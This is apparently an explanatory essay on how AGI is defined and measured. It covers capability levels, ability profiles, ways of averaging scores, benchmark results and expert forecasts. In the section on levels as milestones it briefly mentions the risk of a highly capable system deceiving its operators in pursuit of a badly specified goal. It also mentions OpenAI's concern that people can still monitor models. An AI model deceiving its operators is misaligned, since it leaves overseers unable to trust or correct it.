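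| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming. They rated the models "Emerging AGI" (level 1) overall because most of their other abilities, such as mathematics and factual accuracy, were at that level.

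The levels rest on six principles, which the paper draws from nine earlier definitions:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever process it uses, so consciousness is irrelevant.
2. It should cover both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. It should count what a system has shown it can do, even if nobody has put it to use.
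5. Tests should consist of tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
6. There should be several levels along the way instead of a single finish line.

Feser would reject the first principle, since he thinks no performance amounts to understanding. For people who accept the principle, the scheme makes some disputes easier to settle. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at level 1, the ideas of several other researchers at level 2, and OpenAI's at level 4. Two people can then agree that a system is at level 1 even if only one of them would call it AGI.

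### Which tasks, and how many are "most"

The paper doesn't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people are still generally intelligent. They didn't propose a benchmark, partly because they thought many other institutions and disciplines should help choose the tasks. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, call the levels a first step and have since proposed a list of abilities to test.

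Until somebody fixes the list, a system's level can depend on small choices. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system earns a level by reaching its cut-off on at least eight of them. These are one system's invented results:

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Solving a calculus problem | 99 |
| Writing a short program | 96 |
| Summarising a report | 95 |
| Checking a spreadsheet | 94 |
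| Translating a letter | 93 |
| Answering a legal question | 92 |
| Drafting a press release | 91 |
| Planning a study | 60 |
| Editing a video | 20 |
| Testing a game by playing it | 10 |

The system reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks and the 90th on only seven, so it is Competent. If the testers replace video editing with proofreading, at which the system is in the 97th percentile, it becomes Expert. If they instead replace summarising with transcribing a song, at which it is in the 15th percentile, it drops to Emerging. The level also depends on the meaning of "most": on the original list, the system would be Expert if the rule required seven tasks and Emerging if it required nine.

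Real benchmarks of professional work differ in the same way. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which cover 55 branches of industry. That is about twice its success rate on the freelance projects described below. The two benchmarks also grade work differently, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole gap.

Another criticism is that dividing systems into narrow and general leaves nothing in between. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace this division with a graded scale of generality. One of its upper levels requires a system to work across the majority of human cognitive domains, but the scale also gives credit to a system that handles a third of them. Somebody still has to list the domains, though, and a tester who counts law, tax and accounting as three domains will get a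 different result from one who counts them as one.

### Which people, and why those percentiles

Rebecca Johnson asks which humans a system is being compared with. Above level 1, Morris and colleagues compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English.

They don't always keep to this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better pictures than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, so this doesn't show that DALL-E 2 outperforms 90% of skilled illustrators. It might have been rated a level or two lower if they had compared it with illustrators.

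Applied strictly, the rule sets a standard that perhaps no individual meets. A good lawyer is in the top half of lawyers but would come last among physicists, translators or animators. If the tasks are professional work, "the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks" describes a whole staff of specialists. An ordinary person could meet the standard if the tasks are things nearly every adult does, such as following a recipe or planning a journey. Depending on the task list, "Competent AGI" could therefore mean a machine as able as one person or as able as a large firm.

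The 50th percentile is easy to justify, since an employer may want to know whether a system does better than a typical trained worker. Morris and colleagues don't argue for the 90th and 99th, which seem to be just convenient round numbers. Percentiles also don't show how far apart the ranks are. Suppose the median proofreader finds 94 of the 100 errors in a manuscript, while one at the 90th percentile finds 97 and one at the 99th finds 99. A system that goes from 94 to 99 rises two levels by finding five more errors. In a field where the best people are ten times as productive as the median, the same rise would require a far larger improvement.

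The top percentiles are also hard to measure. Telling the 99th percentile from the 97th requires testing hundreds of skilled people on each task, and for some specialised tasks only a handful of people have the skills.

### OpenAI's five levels and its charter

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale. The names and most of the descriptions below come from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). The details for level 2 come from Bloomberg's report, as carried in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024), and those for level 3 come from Quartz.

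| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI's executives told the staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. The published descriptions include no tests or pass marks. A system could "aid in invention" by helping with one invention or with a thousand. The descriptions also don't specify how much of an organisation's work level 5 requires or how large the organisation is. No single person can do the work of a large company, so a system at level 5 would be well past human level.

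Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI falls on this scale. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A level 5 system may meet this definition, but it is unclear whether a level 4 system would.

The charter's definition is attractive because people who pay for work have their own reasons to check its quality. It also avoids any comparison with a child. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. A system that could do every desk job but no work on a building site might meet the definition by wages but not by hours. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also note that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may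 have no clear market price.

The phrase "outperform humans" is no more exact. Morris and colleagues match the definition to their level 4, the 99th percentile. But the phrase could also mean outperforming more than half the people in a job, which a system slightly better than the median worker does. That reading would put the definition at level 2.

OpenAI now relies less on the term "AGI". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles Altman published that year put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on present concerns.

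### One system on two kinds of work

The order of Google DeepMind's levels follows from their definitions, because any system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. The same is true of many of Piaget's sequences. The order therefore doesn't show how AI develops. OpenAI's definitions don't require a system at one level to have met the lower ones, so whether systems reach the levels in order is a factual question. GPT-6 Astra's results on two benchmarks help to answer it.

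For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research problems with definite answers that nobody could guess or look up. Many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their own recent papers. In one case, the paper dealt with a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem required the same kind of calculation in four dimensions. Adapting the calculation took one of the paper's authors about a day, and the researchers estimate that the few other experts able to do it would have needed several days.

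GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search it solved 46. Chandra and colleagues had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the contributors, they found that the errors were in the human solutions. No other system solved the one problem it failed with web access, and that problem's solution depended partly on bending the terms of the question. The researchers ran the full test only once per system, so another run might give a slightly different score.

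*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI system receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The system succeeds if most of the evaluators decide that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

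In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports 41.3% for the model the company released in November and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

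Astra solved 98% of the physics problems but completed about 21% of the freelance projects, even though a typical task in either set takes a professional in the relevant field about a day. Very few people could do any of the physics calculations, while many could edit a short video. If AI acquired skills in the order that people find natural, Astra should have mastered video editing first.

Part of the difference may come from the marking. Each physics problem has a numerical answer, while a freelance project has to look right to a client. The physicists also had to leave out questions without a checkable answer, which may be the kind AI does worst on. But the Center for AI Safety found a similar pattern within the freelance projects, where evaluators judged all the work the same way. AI systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital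 art and programming that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly.

Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures occurred because the systems couldn't check their own work in projects such as architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. This resembles the division between language and sight in the tests based on child development. It also suggests that Astra's low score comes from particular weaknesses, since a general lack of ability would also have shown in the physics.

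These results make Astra hard to place on OpenAI's scale. Its physics score is good evidence for level 2, which requires only problem-solving. Chandra and colleagues stress that physicists must also choose worthwhile questions and change direction when a problem proves too hard, and in their experience current systems do both poorly. Level 4 requires aiding invention, which Astra did by formalising and checking the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether it reaches level 3 depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent must complete most of the jobs it takes on, Astra falls well short on freelance work, so it has reached level 4 without level 3. If an agent only has to take actions, Astra passes, but so would a program that worked for several days and got everything wrong.

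OpenAI could reply that the levels describe the order in which it expected to build things. The early levels did match the order of its products. ChatGPT came out in 2022, the o-series of reasoning models in 2024 and ChatGPT agent in 2025. But the order of a company's releases doesn't imply that a system at one level has mastered the levels below it.

Astra has no clear place on Google DeepMind's scale either. Chandra and colleagues think that some leading models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations, which would be level 5 for that one task. Astra's 20.8% doesn't translate into a percentile, because it may do excellent work on a fifth of the projects and unusable work on the rest. If a second, equally good group of freelancers did the same projects, they would match or beat the first group at least half the time, but probably not every time, so the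 human level on the index is probably somewhere between 50% and 100%. Finding it would require hiring that second group. If it is near 50%, Fable 5.2's 41.3% is much closer to the human level than to 100%.

### Levels as milestones for risk and policy

The best defence of such levels is that they are milestones for people who have to make decisions, so they need not resemble stages of growth. Biosafety levels, for example, specify which precautions a laboratory must take with a microbe, rather than stages in the microbe's development. Morris and colleagues compare their scheme with the standard levels of driving automation, which give regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary.

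They also attach risks to each level. They expect Expert AGI to cause widespread job losses, but to make fewer of the mistakes that are a problem at lower levels. They think extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, are most likely to emerge at the top two levels. They rate autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone, because people may choose to give a very capable system little freedom. For example, a hospital that used an Expert system only to answer doctors' questions would face different risks from one that let it prescribe drugs.

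This defence removes the need for a human-like order of development, but a milestone still has to be set at the right point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a general level is a poor guide to danger because abilities don't arrive together, and it recommends basing policy on specific capabilities instead, namely advanced cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security through any of these and still not count as AGI because it lacks an unrelated ability, such as folding clothes.

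Astra's results support this argument. A government that waited for Astra to do most professional work well before taking precautions would have relied on the 21% result, when the 98% result might have mattered more. Morris and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a system that learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns much ethical reasoning. They suggest that developers publish the levels a model has reached on different tasks. That would help, but a regulator who acted on the separate ratings would have little use for the overall level.

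A general level is more useful when the risk depends on how many kinds of task a system can do. Job losses across an economy are one such risk, since a system that can do only one kind of work can replace only the people who do it. The Remote Labor Index is a better milestone for this risk than any of the named levels because it measures paid work directly. However, it leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client.

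OpenAI proposed another kind of milestone on 30 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI considers perplexity the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one.

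Thresholds of this kind would be exact and would come in a fixed order without any comparison to people. But perplexity depends on which text the developer tests on, much as a percentile depends on the task list. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ in how well they answer questions about viruses. OpenAI says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which would require a separate test.

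## Profiles that score several abilities separately

A single level doesn't show which kinds of work a system does badly, which an employer or regulator often needs to know. An ability profile shows this because it gives each ability its own score. Two groups of researchers, one in October 2025 and another in March 2026, proposed profiles intended to cover what general intelligence requires. Both took their lists of abilities from research on people.

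### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, one of the paper's 33 authors, later complained that Jensen Huang had announced AGI without a definition.

To make the definition testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities based on more than a century of factor analysis. The general factor is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and below those are dozens of narrow ones. Two narrow abilities belong to the same broad ability if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, by more than the general factor would predict. For example, people who can picture a shape rotated can usually also picture a flat pattern folded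 into a box, so both count as visual processing. Nearly all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow this map, at least roughly.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI by their definition.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
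| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
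| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Its scores also varied within individual abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for working out rules from examples, and none for a card-sorting task in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

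In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. A newer model would almost certainly get higher marks in some areas. GPT-5 got only half marks for working out rules from examples, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests much the same skill. In October 2025 the researchers thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without a newer score nobody can say how close the best system had come by October 2026.

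### Who would score 100

A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they don't use "well-educated" to mean a person with a degree. Many graduates would miss at least one of the sample questions, which include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, an integral, and which note in a tune is out of place.

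The paper reports no human scores, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would get. If a typical graduate scored 80, a system with the same score would match that graduate overall and still be 20 points short of AGI. The paper does limit the standard to what well-educated individuals often know and can do, rather than their combined knowledge.

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues is a list of tasks graded by hand, with no fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and they also advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them. But two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to judge whether a grader's estimate is reasonable. A gap of a few points between models graded by different people would therefore mean little.

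The name of an ability can also mislead, because it may cover different things in different tests. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 of 10 points for working memory, while Shen and colleagues, using tasks modelled on a Wechsler test, put the working memory of the later GPT-5.4 far above the average person's. The newer model may well be better, but the tests also differ. Only 2 of the 10 points in the first test are for remembering text, and GPT-5 earned both. The other 8 are for remembering such things as voices, images and the events of a long film.

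### Adding up GPT-5's ten scores

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their arithmetic mean is 57. Anyone who uses this mean assumes that a gain in one ability makes up for an equal loss in any other, and so that excellent mathematics can compensate for having no long-term memory.

The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. In a geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, but raising the other scores can't offset a zero.

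Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these approaches with a formula that can be more or less strict:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + ... + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. As *p* falls further, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1. Strengths can therefore partly make up for weaknesses, but less so as the weaknesses become more severe.

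| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

Fourati argues for a stricter measure on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, poor working memory limits reasoning and learning. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison fits badly with an arithmetic mean, in which a low score on one ability doesn't reduce the points earned for the others.

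The coherence score has a problem of its own, which is how it treats zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, because otherwise the formula would give 0 whenever *p* was 0 or less. For this reason the paper reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. The choice of number has a large effect:

| GPT-5's memory storage counted as | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
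|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 57.0 | 15 | 23 |
| 1% | 57.1 | 39 | 36 |

The first row is about a point below Fourati's figures because Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5. No test marked out of ten can distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, but going from the lower figure to the higher one raises the coherence score by more than half.

Strict averages also depend on how finely the abilities are divided, because with more parts, it is more likely that one of them is zero. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and most of the marks for its own voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart. Its arithmetic score for auditory processing is 60%, but Fourati's geometric mean of the parts is about 1%.

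In support of the coherence score, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 57%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect the share of puzzles a model solves to match an average over ten abilities.

The best way to average the scores depends on what the system is used for. A newspaper that wants its interviews transcribed needs good speech recognition and can ignore the model's memory. A family that wants an assistant to manage its affairs for a year needs a model with a good memory, and skill at calculus doesn't make up for a bad one.

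The choice among these averages does not affect whether a system is an AGI by this definition. No ability can score above 100, so each average equals 100 only when all ten scores do. The choice affects only statements about partial progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

The same is true of the weights. Treating general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as a single ability would give GPT-5 an average of 47% over eight abilities. Combining the two kinds of long-term memory instead would give it an average of 61% over nine. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while transcribing speech is worth 4.

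Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say they weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, that other weights could be reasonable, and that the total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but has no long-term memory storage, so a kind of amnesia would badly impair it. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

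Burnell and colleagues think that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, leave out parts of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. The framework they published in March 2026 also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- Perception
- Generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- Attention
- Learning
- Memory
- Reasoning
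- Metacognition
- Executive functions, such as planning, resisting an impulse and changing one's approach

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they draw on several basic faculties. To understand why a friend has gone quiet, for instance, a person has to notice the silence, remember what happened earlier and reason about what the friend might feel.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme gives speed a tenth of the total score and has no separate score for attention or metacognition. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it.

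They propose building a profile in three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate the faculty as far as possible. An independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Work out the system's percentile among those people for each faculty.

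The human baseline should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Burnell and colleagues chose this group because many real tasks require abilities that people fully develop only as adults, usually with the help of schooling. Other baselines would be defensible. If testers included adults who had left school earlier, the same system would probably score at higher percentiles.

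The paper includes three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, to illustrate what a tester might find. The first system is below the human median on at least one faculty, so it would probably struggle with some real tasks. The second is above the median on all ten faculties, and the third outperforms practically everyone on all ten. Even for the third, Burnell and colleagues would want more tests before drawing conclusions, because no sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

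Few adults would have the second profile, even though it sounds like an ordinary adult's. Someone who reasons well may have a poor memory or be easily distracted. If scores on each faculty followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with this profile as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system that did so on all ten would be more consistently able than most people.

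### What the Kaggle contest produced

Most of the tests needed to put the framework into practice don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to create some of them with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design a benchmark for one of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Prizes totalled $200,000.

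The results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, the company Eros GenAI won one of the four $25,000 grand prizes for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI had written another winning entry. Even if that is true, whether that entry's benchmark works depends on what its questions measure. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one entrant describes working with a partner to win a prize for executive functions.

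For example, an entry described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) tests planning by asking a model to assign employees to shifts. A conventional program works out the best possible schedule, and the model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well its schedule compares. The problems have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
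| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average of the four but comes second on the large schedules, where it beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points. The manager of a small café and the manager of a hospital would therefore rank the two models differently, even though they want the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the older GPT-5 full marks for planning, and one of their sample tasks is to plan a trip to three cities. A model could pass that task and still fail to schedule a hospital's staff.

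The contest produced candidate tests but no completed profile of any model. A profile also needs human scores, and the shift-scheduling benchmark compares models' schedules with the best possible schedule instead of with people's schedules.

### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, takes a different approach that starts with the tasks. They wrote 18 scales, each for one kind of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They had a language model use these scales to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, then looked at which questions 15 language models got right.

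A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers questions that make different demands on logical reasoning, with these invented results:

| Demand for logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 98% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 5% |

Its success rate passes 50% midway between levels 3 and 4, so its ability is about 3.5.

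An ordinary benchmark score depends on the mix of questions. On a benchmark with 50 questions at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 20 at level 3, the model gets 49 + 27 + 14 = 90 out of 100. On one with 20 questions at level 3, 30 at level 4 and 50 at level 5, the same model gets 14 + 9 + 2.5, or about 26. Its ability is 3.5 in both cases, and that figure also helps predict how it will do on new questions. The model can probably answer a question that requires level 2 reasoning and little else, but probably not one that requires level 5.

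Schedule size in the Kaggle entry works like a simple scale of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 50 on the large schedules, while GPT-5.4 dropped below 50 somewhere between medium and large. A manager would learn more from the size at which a model drops below 50 than from its average over the three sizes.

Demand scales have limits too. A different team might have chosen other demands for the 18 scales or put the boundaries between levels elsewhere. The accuracy of the ratings depends on the language model that made them. Many questions make several demands at once, so it can be hard to tell which one caused a model to fail. Like a universal intelligence score, a level of 3.5 can't be matched to a human stage until people have answered the same questions.

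### Whether human abilities are the right parts for a machine

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities by how they correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in machines. Poor sight and poor reading often go together in people because most people read with their eyes. A language model takes in text directly, so it can read without being able to see. GPT-4, for example, earned 6 of the 10 points for reading and writing and none for vision. The factor analyses of AI models described earlier also found between one and three factors, not ten, though they used mostly text benchmarks and could hardly have found a separate factor for hearing.

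Burnell and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities that aren't on their list. Some machines can already sense distance with lasers, for example. They reply that their framework is a starting point to revise, and that it concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They have already added text perception, which people don't have as a separate sense. They require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

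How well this reply works depends on what the profile is used for. A list of human abilities is suited to testing the claim that a system can do whatever people can do, even if the machine's abilities are organised quite differently. But people also use profiles to predict how a system will do at untested work. In a person, a low planning score suggests trouble with any long project. Assuming the same of a machine requires separate evidence, which Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to collect. They recommend testing a system directly on the work it will do before anyone relies on it.

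The two groups also differ over what counts as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize "capability contortions", their term for using one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread the whole record of a project each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They think such workarounds give an illusion of generality, and suggest that real long-term memory might instead be a component that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. Burnell and colleagues would judge memory only by how well a system keeps track of information over time.

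Suppose an assistant writes everything its user tells it in a file and searches the file before each reply. If it recalls last week's address as reliably as a person would, it gets credit for memory under Burnell and colleagues' approach, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call its use of the file a contortion. Their strongest argument is that rereading a long record is slow and expensive, and fails when a task takes days or weeks. Testers can check this by giving the assistant a task that lasts a month. If it passes, the objection that it used a file is much weaker, since people keep diaries. If it fails, its memory score will be low under either approach.

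A profile still doesn't assign a stage. Somebody has to add a rule, and reasonable rules disagree. Here are three that a person might use to decide whether GPT-5 was at least halfway to AGI, given its ten scores:

| Rule | GPT-5's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 50% | 57% | Halfway |
| At least half of the abilities are at 50% or more | 5 of 10 | Halfway |
| Every ability is at 50% or more | 5 of 10 | Not halfway |

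Hendrycks and colleagues' rule for AGI is a full score on every ability. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence, but they don't say which percentiles would show that a system matches it. Neither group has a rule for when to call a system a "toddler" or a "high-school student". GPT-5's scores would put it above most high-school students in mathematics, where it gets full marks, and below most toddlers in storing memories, where it gets zero.

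## How the definition chosen changes forecasts and contracts

The definition of AGI matters more when forecasters use it to predict when AGI will arrive, or companies write it into a contract, than when people debate whether GPT-5 was halfway there. An October 2023 survey of AI researchers provides the clearest evidence of how much the definition affects forecasts.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

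*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything.

One version concerned high-level machine intelligence, which the researchers defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned the full automation of labour, which requires every occupation to be fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both versions, the researchers told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider only whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt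 it.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, and 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They had asked the same two questions in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey's date for occupations, which was 122 years away.

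| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Chance differences between two random groups of this size are very unlikely to explain a 69-year gap, especially one that appeared in all three surveys.

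The wording also changed the forecasts more than a year of unusually fast progress did. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

Another answer from 2023 fits badly with both. The respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. The 2050 forecast was also far too late, since OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, within three years.

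Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possible causes. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. They told only the respondents who answered about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

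The list of occupations seems a better explanation for the gap than physical work. When respondents named the last occupations to be automatable, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science, and few people with those answers can have been thinking mainly of manual work. The researchers could test the effect of the list by asking about surgeons before the question about tasks. If physical work is the explanation instead, the two groups had different events in mind, and the gap reflects a real difference in definition.

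The method of calculating the date probably enlarges the gap. For a 10% chance, the two versions gave 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. But when the estimated probability rises slowly over time, a small difference in it becomes a long delay. If the chance of full automation rises by half a percentage point a year, lowering the estimate by ten points delays the 50% date by 20 years.

Even under a single definition, forecasts varied with how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that AI would meet the definition, while the other half gave the chance within a set number of years. For the definition covering every task, the first method put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The researchers did not know which method was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight and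 got a combined date of 2047.

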